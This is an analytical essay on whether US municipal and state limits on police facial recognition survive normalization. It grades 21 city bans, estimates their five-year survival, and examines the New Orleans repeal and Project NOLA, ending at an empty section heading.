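# Do legal limits on biometric surveillance survive once the technology becomes normal?

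## What do limits on biometric surveillance forbid, and what counts as a limit surviving?

Biometric surveillance means identifying or following people by measurements of their bodies, such as their face, iris, voice or the way they walk. Most of the recent laws against it address facial recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to confirm or find a person's identity. Engineers have worked on facial recognition since the 1960s, and it became much more accurate after 2014, when developers began using neural networks trained on very large collections of photographs. People now use it to unlock phones and board flights, and police use it to identify people in crime footage.

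In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition. By 2024 about two dozen American cities, counties and states had voted for bans, and other states had set conditions on police use. The European Union has since restricted live use by police. Lawmakers wrote many of these limits when the technology was unfamiliar to the public. It is much more familiar now, and some scholars expect such limits to give way as people get used to being watched. To test that expectation, we need to know what the laws forbid, which depends on how a face search works.

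### How a face search works

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, outlines how facial recognition works. The software finds the face in an image, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts the square into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person, despite changes in lighting, pose or age, and dissimilar templates from photographs of different people. A short piece of code then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score.

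Each developer uses its own scale for the score, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs what the numbers mean. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. A low score may only mean that one of the pictures is blurred.

The owner of the system therefore has to set a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests that Britain's measurement institute carried out for the Home Office, and they show how much the threshold affects the results. The laboratory took the software behind the UK's Police National Database and ran good-quality photographs of actors and police cadets against about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right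 person in 91.9 percent of the searches where that person was in the database, and it made no false matches. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04 percent of the time for White subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. Two police forces using the same software under the same law could therefore expose the people in their databases to very different risks by setting different thresholds.

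Criminal investigators usually apply no similarity threshold. The software gives them a candidate list of the most similar faces, ranked by score, even if the person they want is not in the database. An officer then decides whether any of the faces is the right one. The National Academies calculate that if a reviewer wrongly accepts one non-matching face in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake over a list of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Forensic examiners make mistakes too. In a 2017 test, they had three months to judge 20 pairs of photographs, and only 7 of 57 got every pair right.

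Picture quality matters at least as much as the software. When both the search photo and the database photos were standard mugshots, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry among 12 million identities in 99.9 percent of searches. None of the algorithms tested that year could identify one of the Boston Marathon bombers from a blurred frame taken from above.

### Verification, retrospective search and live facial recognition

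The same software can be used for purposes that lawmakers may want to treat differently. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Retrospective search compares a face from a photo or recording with a database after the event. Live facial recognition, which EU law calls "real-time remote biometric identification", scans the faces of passers-by on camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist.

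At a railway station owned by a city, face recognition might have three uses. A clerk opens the ticket office by looking at a lock, which compares her face with the one template she agreed to store. After a passenger is stabbed, a detective compares a still from the station's recording with a mugshot database. The police then put cameras over the entrance and check all 100,000 daily passengers against a watchlist. If the system wrongly flags one passenger in 10,000, officers will have ten innocent people to stop every day. Even with no errors, the police could add anyone they liked to the watchlist and learn when that person took a train. A council might reasonably allow the lock, require a warrant for the detective's search and forbid the cameras over the entrance.

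Not every law draws these lines. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) defines face recognition as a process that helps in "identifying or verifying" a person by the face, so it covers the clerk's lock as well as the cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that favours bans, compared 17 local bans and found that some made exceptions for staff phones, for locks on restricted buildings, or for software that blurs faces in footage before it is released.

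### Why the first limits passed

San Francisco was the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the part of 2023 it covers. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use, according to a trade association's tally that MacMillan (2024) cited in the Washington Post.

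The ABA Journal observed in 2019 that, before the bans, communities debating a police technology weighed its benefits and drawbacks and then almost always adopted it, with some promise of oversight. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the magazine that she had never before seen communities put a moratorium on the use of a surveillance technology.

Councils and campaigners gave three main reasons. The first was error. MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans who had sued over wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The second was racial bias. Six of those seven were Black, and the council of Jackson, Mississippi, objected that the software misidentifies people of color, women and children. The third was that governments could track whole populations. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic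 Face Surveillance Ban* carried a coalition's warning that the technology would vastly expand the government's power to track people's daily lives.

The argument from error weakens as the technology improves, while the argument from tracking gets stronger because a system that seldom errs is better at following people. The National Academies show that one developer's error rates fell by about half each year, although the same study concludes that demographic differences persist even in the most accurate algorithms. On the day San Francisco voted, EFF argued that the problem of real-time tracking would remain even if developers stopped their systems from misidentifying women and people of color. A limit that its supporters defended mainly on grounds of accuracy may therefore lose its justification even if nobody has grown used to surveillance.

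### The kinds of limit

A ban forbids named bodies to use a technology, with few or no exceptions and no end date. American local bans bind the city's or county's own departments but not federal agencies. The stricter ones, such as Berkeley's, also forbid staff to use information from facial recognition searches that someone else ran. A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, lasting until a set date or until lawmakers act. The date may be set by a sunset clause, which ends a law unless lawmakers renew it. California's prohibition on facial recognition with police body cameras expired this way in January 2023.

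Warrant rules and crime lists allow police to run retrospective searches but restrict when they can do so. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states with some limit on police use at the end of 2024. Four required a warrant, a court order or a showing of probable cause, and six confined searches to serious crimes. Laperruque, who works for a civil liberties group, argues that a warrant requirement does little to hinder honest investigators, since a picture of someone committing a crime already supplies probable cause, but stops police from cataloguing faces at a protest. Seven states also forbid police to make an arrest on a match alone. This rule is weaker because an officer can satisfy it with an identification by a witness who has just seen the software's suggestion.

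A surveillance oversight ordinance requires agencies to get elected officials' approval and publish reports before or while using surveillance technology. It usually covers much more than facial recognition, and it doesn't forbid any use that a majority of the council approves. Several of the ordinances listed in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a study by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, also include a private right of action, which lets individuals or groups sue over a breach.

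Consent rules apply to companies. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) reports that 23 states had passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data by August 2025, with Colorado among those that require companies to ask for consent. Such a law may not restrict the police. The Texas statute, for example, covers the capture of biometric identifiers for commercial purposes, according to the Montana Legislature's *Other States on Facial Recognition*.

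### Survival on paper and survival in practice

A limit survives on paper if the prohibition is still in law, and in practice if those it binds do not do what it forbids, either directly or through others. A warrant rule, for example, survives in practice if searches happen only with warrants. A limit can survive on paper but not in practice. Austin's council prohibited facial recognition and the use of information obtained from it in 2020, but MacMillan found that the city's police later received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring department.

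A four-way scale distinguishes these outcomes. In 2020, the council of Marlow, an invented city, forbade all city departments to use facial recognition or the results of anyone else's searches. The table illustrates the scale with four possible histories of that ban.

| Grade | On paper | In practice | Marlow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Prohibition stands | Forbidden conduct does not occur | Detectives work without face searches; staff may still unlock phones by face |
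| Narrowed by carve-out | Prohibition stands, with an exception for some surveillance | Police act within the exception | The council now lets detectives search faces in child abduction cases |
| Bypassed | Prohibition stands | Police get the forbidden result anyway | Detectives email stills to the county sheriff, who sends back names |
| Repealed or lapsed | Prohibition is gone | Police may use the technology | The council struck out the ban, or an end date passed without renewal |

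A carve-out is an exception that allows a forbidden use for a stated purpose, device or agency. It lowers the grade only if it permits surveillance of the public, so the one for Marlow's phones does not count. A carve-out may date from the original vote or be added later, but only a later one is a sign of erosion. A ban counts as bypassed if officers breach it repeatedly without consequence, but not if one officer breaches it and the department finds and punishes the breach. If Marlow had both the abduction exception and the emails to the sheriff, its ban would be graded bypassed, the lower of the two grades.

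The wording of the law determines whether police who use a facial recognition match from another body are relying on a carve-out or bypassing the limit. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reported that police saw loopholes in the bans, but EFF found that 12 of the 17 ordinances it examined did not exempt information that another body had obtained through facial recognition. Under the other five, a detective who accepts such a match may be acting lawfully.

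"Intact" is also the hardest grade to establish. Investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports, and prosecutors in most places have no duty to disclose them, so a lack of known violations may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

### The normalization thesis as a chain

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, give the fullest statement of the fear that limits will not last. A "nick" is a loss of privacy too small to trigger legal protection, such as a doorbell camera. They argue that repeated nicks get people used to being watched and then resigned to it, so that citizens and lawmakers judge the next intrusion by a lower standard. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023) adds that the harm would be greatest for racialized communities, who are already disproportionately watched, arrested and imprisoned.

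Much of this argument concerns law that takes its standard from public expectations, such as the American constitutional test of a reasonable expectation of privacy. The wording of a statutory ban, by contrast, doesn't change when expectations do, and Hartzog and colleagues themselves recommend bans as a remedy. Normalization can end a ban only through politics. Deployment must spread, people must get used to it, political support for the limit must fall as a result, and lawmakers must then remove the limit or let it lapse. A repeal is evidence of the last step but only weak evidence of the earlier ones.

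Deployment is the easiest part to check. Cancelled contracts, or fewer cameras and searches, would be evidence against it. In Britain, deployment appears to be growing. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes tests of software intended for a new national facial matching service. Under a ban, however, residents can encounter the technology only through phones, airports, shops and other agencies. If they encounter it less than people elsewhere do, they should get used to it more slowly, and habituation would be a poor explanation for a quick repeal.

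Habituation means that people react less to monitoring after repeated exposure to it. Steady poll results as cameras multiply would be evidence against it. Experiments in which people with long exposure object as strongly as newcomers would be stronger evidence, since a good experiment rules out other causes. Resignation makes both kinds of evidence harder to interpret. People who stop complaining because it seems useless have not come to approve of monitoring, and might still vote for a limit if a candidate offered one.

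People who are used to a technology may still vote to limit it. A traveller can enjoy boarding a plane by face scan and still want the police kept from scanning a public square. The step from familiarity to weaker support for limits would fail if people grew more comfortable with verification but still supported limits on police, or if support fell for another reason, most obviously crime. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), the New Orleans police chief asked for the repeal of a ban after homicide reports rose 67 percent in two years. The ban had taken effect only the year before, which left the city little time to get used to the technology.

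Lawmakers may repeal a limit that most voters still favour because the police press them to, or a higher level of government may override it, which lawyers call preemption. Lawmakers may also keep a limit that voters have stopped caring about, since repeal takes effort. In these cases, the law's survival would not depend on public opinion. Acceptance that rises only after a repeal also cannot have caused it. The chain runs in only one direction, whereas Adam Schwartz, an EFF attorney quoted by the Texas television station KVIA, saw a "pendulum swing" in the bans and their later reversals. New limits in places where the technology is already common would fit his description better than the chain.

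## How many of the American bans are still in force?

Between May 2019 and December 2021, at least 21 American cities and counties banned their own departments from using facial recognition and set no end date. New Orleans repealed its ban in 2022, and no other repeal is known. The bans have lasted well on paper but are weaker in practice. Seven of the remaining 20 have let police use some face matches since the day they passed, and police in two other cities obtained matches from outside agencies despite bans on using them. The other 11 bans may be intact.

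### The bans and their grades

All 21 laws ban the police from using the technology themselves, and some extend the ban to other local departments. The third column of the table lists notable terms but not every exception.

| Place | Enacted | Notable terms at enactment | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | May 2019 | Exempts the federally regulated airport and port | Narrowed or bypassed |
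| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | General ban on city use | Presumed intact |
| Oakland, California | September 2019 | Also bars use of other agencies' systems | Presumed intact; widened in 2021 |
| Berkeley, California | October 2019 | Police may keep evidence from a search they did not ask for | Narrowed at enactment |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Staff who break the ban face discipline | Presumed intact |
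| Northampton, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Police and the ACLU disagree on whether outside matches are allowed | Narrowed at enactment, if the police are right |
| Alameda, California | December 2019 | Police may benefit from other agencies' searches | Narrowed at enactment |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | January 2020 | General ban on city use | Presumed intact |
| Santa Cruz, California | June 2020 | Council may approve a use by resolution | Presumed intact |
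| Boston, Massachusetts | June 2020 | Police may receive outside matches but not request them | Narrowed at enactment |
| Austin, Texas | 2020 | Also bars use of information from face searches | Bypassed |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | July 2020 | Police may use matches from outside police agencies | Narrowed at enactment |
| Portland, Maine | August 2020 | Allows face locks for staff who opt in | Presumed intact |
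| Jackson, Mississippi | 2020 | Bars police use | Presumed intact |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | Companion law covers businesses open to the public | Presumed intact |
| Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | September 2020 | Exempts systems run by other government bodies | Narrowed at enactment |
| Madison, Wisconsin | December 2020 | Exempts searches for trafficking victims, exploited children and missing children | Narrowed at enactment |
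| New Orleans, Louisiana | December 2020 | Also bars matches generated with a city official's knowledge | Repealed, July 2022 |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | February 2021 | Also bars requesting or knowingly using outside matches | Presumed intact |
| King County, Washington | June 2021 | Allows software that blurs faces before footage is released | Presumed intact |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | December 2021 | General ban on city use | Presumed intact |

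"Presumed intact" means that nobody has reported a repeal, a later exception for police or a pattern of breaches. Only a city's current code can settle whether its ban still stands, and the evidence for most of these cities is less direct. The exception is Madison, whose website listed the ban as chapter 23.64 of the city's ordinances in March 2026. The City of Berkeley's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) shows staff asking the council in May to approve policies for drones and cameras under chapter 2.99, to which the council added its ban in 2019. The Santa Cruz ban, *Chapter 9.85* (2020), was still in the municipal code in April 2024.

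Nobody keeps a complete register. EFF's list of 17 bans still includes New Orleans but omits Worcester, where the council voted unanimously for a ban, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. It also omits Hamden, Connecticut, where the Tenth Amendment Center, a states' rights group, describes a ban, and Sebastopol, California, which has one in its code. Campaigners who miss a small town's ban could also miss its repeal. Springfield, Massachusetts, is on EFF's list but not in the table, because it passed a moratorium that was due to end in 2025, according to Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

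Events in Boston give reason to doubt that police comply everywhere. The city passed a separate surveillance oversight ordinance in 2021. *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that for the third year in a row the city's police had used social media monitoring tools without the council's approval. They kept using two of the tools after the council voted against them in July 2025. Councillors learned this from the annual report that the ordinance requires police to file, and they probably would not have known about the tools without it. *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026) reports that all but one of the councillors have backed stricter rules. None of this concerned facial recognition, but a department that ignores one council vote on surveillance may not be obeying another.

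### Exceptions from the start

Most of the exceptions that matter for policing concern matches supplied by someone else. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not restrict the databases and technology of other government bodies. Council member Ricky Burgess, who voted for it under protest, told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition," The Markup reported. Easthampton's council made an exception for evidence from outside police agencies, according to the Tenth Amendment Center. Berkeley has one of the stricter bans, but even there, *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (Harrison and Davila, 2019), as proposed to the council, allowed evidence about a specific crime if the city had not solicited the face search that produced it.

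Santa Cruz's council can approve facial recognition by resolution if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology, that civil rights are safe and that the technology will not perpetuate bias. In Oregon, the City of Portland's *Portland City Biometrics Ordinance* likewise presents its restrictions as a precaution until the technology is certified and safe to use. Better accuracy would help meet both cities' conditions. The City of Somerville's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) begins by objecting that face surveillance in public is like making everyone display photo identification at all times. That objection would still apply if the technology became more accurate.

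Councils have also broadened bans. Oakland's 2019 ordinance already stopped its police from using other agencies' systems, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition*. EFF reported that in January 2021 the council voted unanimously to extend the ban to voice recognition, other biometric surveillance and software that predicts crime. Portland, Oregon, went further than any other city by extending its ban to restaurants, shops and other private premises open to the public. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, and a business association asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The Markup found only one exception in the law, for uses needed to comply with federal, state or local law.

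### Madison and Minneapolis

Madison's council passed its ban by 17 votes to 2. According to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology*, the ban exempted searches to identify or locate missing children and victims of human trafficking or child sexual exploitation. Madison's police already worked with outside facial recognition companies on such cases. Acting Chief Vic Wahl said the technology had helped his officers remove 12 juveniles from trafficking that year, and he wanted to be able to use it for other serious crimes.

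The council refused, voting 14 to 5 against a rival proposal that would have let police search for missing adults, identify the dead and look for suspects in serious felonies that threatened public safety. Madison's police may therefore use facial recognition to find a missing child, but they have no general permission to use it to identify a robbery suspect. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, the ordinance also exempts evidence about a specific crime if no city department generated or requested it, so police can still receive a suspect's name from someone else's search.

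Minneapolis police had relied on the Hennepin County sheriff's facial recognition system, and county records showed that they used it 237 times in five years, or nearly once a week, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. Council members wrote the ban to stop this. Under Fletcher's *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021), city staff may not knowingly ask for, accept or rely on the results of anyone else's face search. Berkeley and Madison let police keep a match they did not request, but Minneapolis staff who discover they have received one by accident must stop using it and delete it as far as the law permits.

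The exceptions are narrow. Staff may unlock phones with their faces, blur faces in footage and hold a suspect's phone as evidence even if it contains the software. Employees may use face locks at closed workplaces if they can opt out. The city may buy a product with built-in facial recognition only if it needs the product for something else, cannot remove the feature, does not use it and tells the council about it.

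Any department can ask for a further exception, but it must explain why it needs one and how it would monitor the use. The council must hold a public hearing and find that the exception fits the ordinance's aims of preventing discrimination and protecting privacy and public trust. This makes the ban easier to loosen than one the council would have to amend.

Enforcement is less strict than the prohibition. Residents must give the city 30 days to correct a violation before they can ask a court to order it to comply, and the ordinance gives them no right to damages. The ordinance also keeps unlawfully obtained matches out of evidence, a rule EFF has praised, but only in proceedings "under the City's jurisdiction". State courts try serious crimes in Minnesota, so the rule may not keep a match out of a prosecution. The city clerk must report violations to the council every year. Police Chief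 Medaria Arradondo objected that the council had not consulted him. The ACLU of Minnesota replied that the subject had come up in its quarterly meetings with him.

### Estimating five-year survival

The yearly rate of repeal, r, is the number of repeals divided by the number of years each ban has been in force, summed across all the bans. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a ban will survive five years is e^(−5r), where e is about 2.718.

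By the start of December 2026, the 21 bans had been in force for a combined 132 years. This counts each ban from the month of the vote, except Austin's and Jackson's, which are counted from the middle of 2020. San Francisco's ban accounts for 7.6 of those years, Worcester's for 5.0 and New Orleans's for 1.6. With one repeal, the annual repeal rate, r, is 1/132, or 0.0076, which implies that a ban has a 96 percent chance of lasting five years (e^(−0.038)).

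One repeal is too little data to estimate the yearly rate precisely. If repeals are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to 4.2 percent, so five-year survival could be as low as 81 percent. Estimated survival falls further if weakened bans count as failures.

| What counts as failure | Failures | Yearly rate | Five-year survival | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
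| Repeal | 1 | 0.8% | 96% | 81% to almost 100% |
| Repeal, or narrowing or bypassing after enactment | 3 | 2.3% | 89% | 72% to 98% |
| Any grade below intact, including exceptions at enactment | 10 | 7.6% | 69% | 50% to 83% |

The second row adds Austin and San Francisco to New Orleans. Including San Francisco is a judgment call, because EFF describes its police using a match that another agency had run, but the police said officers had already recognized the suspect. The third row adds the seven bans that were narrow from the beginning. The formula fits this row badly because it assumes that bans fail at a steady rate over time, whereas these seven councils wrote the exceptions into the original laws. The plain count, 11 of 21 presumed intact, better summarizes how much the bans now prevent.

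Missing information could affect the estimates as much as chance. Two unreported repeals would reduce the first estimate from 96 to about 89 percent. Adding Springfield and counting the scheduled end of its moratorium as a failure would instead give 93 percent.

The ranges are probably too narrow, because the bans are not independent. Seven of the 21 are in Massachusetts and five are in California, and a law in either state overriding local bans could end all of that state's at once. Crime can also put pressure on many cities at the same time. In May 2022, Reuters reported that several state and local limits were under threat, which it linked to a surge in crime and lobbying by developers.

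These places also chose to ban the technology, and nearly all of them vote heavily Democratic. Where support was weak, a ban often never became law, so it could not be repealed. In West Lafayette, Indiana, the council advanced a ban by only 5 to 4, and the mayor promised to veto it, according to Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use*. The survival rate in places like Berkeley and Cambridge is therefore a poor guide to how a ban would fare in a closely divided city, or in one that had a ban imposed on it.

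The effect of a ban's age is also hard to separate from the effect of events, because councils passed all 21 bans within 31 months. Every ban was less than four years old when crime became a leading argument against them in 2022. If growing familiarity with facial recognition were causing repeals, repeals should become more common as the bans age. The only known repeal came after 19 months, and none is known in the four years since. That counts a little against the normalization thesis, but the oldest ban is only seven and a half years old, and familiarity may take longer than that to change a council's vote.

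## Why were some bans repealed or allowed to lapse?

Pressure from police explains the repeals better than public familiarity with the technology does. New Orleans repealed its ban in July 2022, during a surge in murders, after the mayor and the police had spent months asking for the technology back. Residents had little chance to get used to facial recognition before then, because officials had told them for years that the city did not use it. Virginia replaced its ban on local police use after one year, and Vermont added an exception to its ban for child exploitation cases. Limits in California and Baltimore had end dates written into the laws and lapsed when lawmakers did not renew them.

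### The New Orleans ban and its repeal

New Orleans began installing police cameras across the city in late 2017, and for more than two years officials promised not to use facial recognition. In November 2020 the police admitted that detectives had been using it since at least 2018, according to *Neighborhoods Watched*, an investigation by the local news site The Lens. The department justified its earlier denials by saying that the city did not own the software. Detectives had obtained searches through a state intelligence centre. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told the council he had not known that his department had access.

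The council passed the ban a month later by 6 votes to 1. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* reports that the ban also covered predictive policing, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to intercept calls. By then the council had dropped a proposed ban on license plate readers and a plan to require approval and regular reports for all the city's surveillance.

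Council members Jason Williams and Helena Moreno, two of the ban's supporters, argued for forbidding facial recognition as a precaution until the council had a comprehensive policy or the software became more reliable and less biased. Although the ban had no end date, the police could use this argument against it by writing a policy.

The New Orleans council approved police use of facial recognition in 2022, after the city had banned it. New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of that year, far more per head than any other American city, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and several civic and business groups argued that the depleted force needed the technology to catch killers. Before the vote, the police drafted rules with several layers of human review. Ten national groups warned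 of wrongful arrests and urged the council to strengthen the ban instead, Dave (2022) reported for Reuters.

On July 21 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request face searches when investigating any of 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape, stalking and battery of a police officer. Insurance Journal (2022) called this a partial reversal, because predictive policing and tracking by characteristics remained banned. Five of the seven council seats had changed hands since the ban passed, so the vote is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

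The two members who voted against repeal, JP Morrell and Lesli Harris, joined Moreno in proposing stricter terms two weeks later. Their first draft required an officer to get approval from a judge or magistrate before each search and to swear that all other ways of identifying the person had failed. The city's criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The council removed the approval requirement and passed the rest by 6 votes to 0, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Some news reports nevertheless described a judge's approval as part of the new law.

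The August ordinance requires police to send the council quarterly reports on their searches and any resulting arrests. It also forbids searches to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The decision to search stays within the police department. *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's rules, would have a lieutenant approve each request.

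### Project NOLA and the attempt to legalize live use

The 2022 rules allowed retrospective searches but not live facial recognition, which a private network was already supplying or would soon supply. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the network, a nonprofit called Project NOLA, in 2009. Homes, bars, churches and other hosts pay to connect cameras on their property, and the network now has more than 5,000. Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras can run it, mostly in and around the French Quarter.

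Project NOLA's staff load pictures of people they are looking for into a watchlist, and the cameras compare passing faces with it. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported that the list had about 250 people in December 2025, with hundreds of alerts on busy days. Some are wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde adds others himself because he believes they are involved in serious crime. Until April 2025, the system also sent possible matches and their locations to New Orleans officers through a phone app.

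Stanley (2026), an analyst at the ACLU, writes in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that staff can also enter a name or picture and retrieve every appearance of that person in the network's last 30 days of recordings. Stanley says the system played a part in dozens of arrests and that the police did not tell the people they arrested about its use.

Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local nonprofit, argued that the police had technically broken no law, because the city's rules let them use unrequested results from a system they did not control. The exception the council wrote in 2020, however, covered only evidence produced without the city's request or knowledge, and officers with the app on their phones knew where the alerts came from.

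Anne Kirkpatrick, who led the police by then, doubted that the alerts were legal. In April 2025, while the Washington Post was asking about them, she stopped them in the district that includes the French Quarter. She extended the order to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. The Post published its investigation in May. Kirkpatrick still wanted the technology, but she wanted the city to run it.

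Council members Eugene Green, who had proposed the 2022 repeal, and Oliver Thomas then introduced an ordinance to authorize live use. French (2025) reports in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that the ordinance would have covered searches for missing people and investigations of 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could have hired Project NOLA or built their own system. The ordinance prohibited use for immigration enforcement, but a new state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. Morrell said he would vote no because the city could not keep its promise when the state was threatening officials with jail.

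Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025 while running for mayor. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that his campaign said the proposal needed more study, including of the new state law. In Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*, Edith Romero of Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group, says her coalition's meetings and public events forced the withdrawal. Both accounts could be true, since the campaigners had been warning about immigration enforcement all summer.

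The evidence on what police did next is mixed. Project NOLA said that police requests fell by nearly 80 percent after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers they could be disciplined for using its system. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that the live alerts were still off late that year. But Stanley cites emails that a privacy researcher obtained under public records law. They show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November so that he could find suspects by face. The department dismissed a complaint, saying that sending these requests was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026, though the researcher has received no records from after November.

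No council vote on facial recognition is known in 2026, so the 2022 rules still apply. The council did act on police drones in August, when it unanimously ordered quarterly public reports on their use, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Later that month Mayor Moreno, who had supported the 2020 ban, decided that the city would not apply for a share of a $300 million federal programme that pays for police technology in return for help with deportations. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the city was short of money and that its leaders had seriously considered applying.

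### Virginia, California, Baltimore and Vermont

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police, but not state police, from buying or using facial recognition unless a state statute expressly allowed it. Some departments near Washington had been sharing a regional face-search system, which shut down when the law took effect. The following year, the legislature allowed local and campus police to use the technology for listed purposes. The software must find the right person at least 98 percent of the time in federal tests, a match alone cannot justify an arrest, and police may not track people through public places in real time. Scott Surovell, a Democratic state senator, sponsored the change. Insurance Journal linked this and other reversals to crime and lobbying.

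California's AB 1215, passed in 2019, banned police from using facial recognition on body cameras or their footage. No department in the state was known to be doing so, and Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had said a few months earlier that it would not add face matching for the time being. The law was due to expire on January 1, 2023. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reported that a bill to make it permanent failed in 2022. A later bill to restore it also failed. According to Gizmodo, Jennifer Jones of the ACLU of Northern California accused police departments of "exploiting people's fears" about crime to gain power.

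Baltimore's 2021 ban on facial recognition applied to most city agencies and, unusually, to private businesses and residents, who could face criminal penalties. It exempted the police, which the state then controlled, so they could keep searching faces in a state database. The ban was set to expire at the end of 2022 unless the council studied the matter and extended it, and the council let it lapse.

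In 2020, Vermont barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorized it by law. Within a year, the legislature had made one exception, which lets police investigating the sexual exploitation of children search lawfully seized devices for the face of a victim or an identified suspect. They may not search for that face anywhere else. Because the exception does not permit surveillance of the public, it would not lower Vermont's grade on the scale used for the city bans.

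| Place | What changed | Trigger | Who pressed for it | Earlier police use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Ban repealed, 2022 | Surge in murders | Mayor, police, business groups | Yes, but officials denied it |
| Virginia | Ban replaced by conditions, 2022 | Rising crime and lobbying | Police and developers | Yes, in some departments |
| California | Body camera ban expired, 2023 | End date | Police opposed renewal | None known on body cameras |
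| Baltimore | Ban expired, end of 2022 | End date | Nobody needed to | Yes, and the ban exempted it |
| Vermont | Exception added, 2021 | Child exploitation cases | Investigators | No routine use known |

### Had people got used to it?

The reversals came too soon for growing familiarity to be a likely cause. Vermont, Virginia, New Orleans and Baltimore changed course or let their limits end within two years, and California did so within a little over three. Police in California did not have face-matching body cameras, so people there could not have grown used to them.

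New Orleans police used facial recognition for at least two years without residents knowing, and the city council banned it within weeks of finding out. Michigan Public found that even in December 2025, most people on Bourbon Street seemed unaware that the cameras overhead could identify them. The repeal is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to surveillance they know about.

Some people who dealt closely with the system seem to have become more comfortable with it. Tim Blake, whose French Quarter bar hosts one of the face-matching cameras, told Michigan Public that he supports surveillance more than he did ten years ago because he and his staff feel safer. Green defended live facial recognition in 2025 by saying, "Everybody has it and uses it," which is close to what we would expect a lawmaker to say if the normalization thesis were right.

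Williams drafted the original version of the 2020 ordinance with Eye on Surveillance and told the council that the technology was flawed. By 2025 he was the city's district attorney and compared an alert from Project NOLA to a call from a neighbour who had seen a crime through her window. He may have become used to facial recognition, or he may have changed his view because his job was now to prosecute people. Familiarity among officials could affect whether a ban lasts even if the public never notices the cameras, but his case alone cannot show which explanation is right.

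### Crime and police pressure

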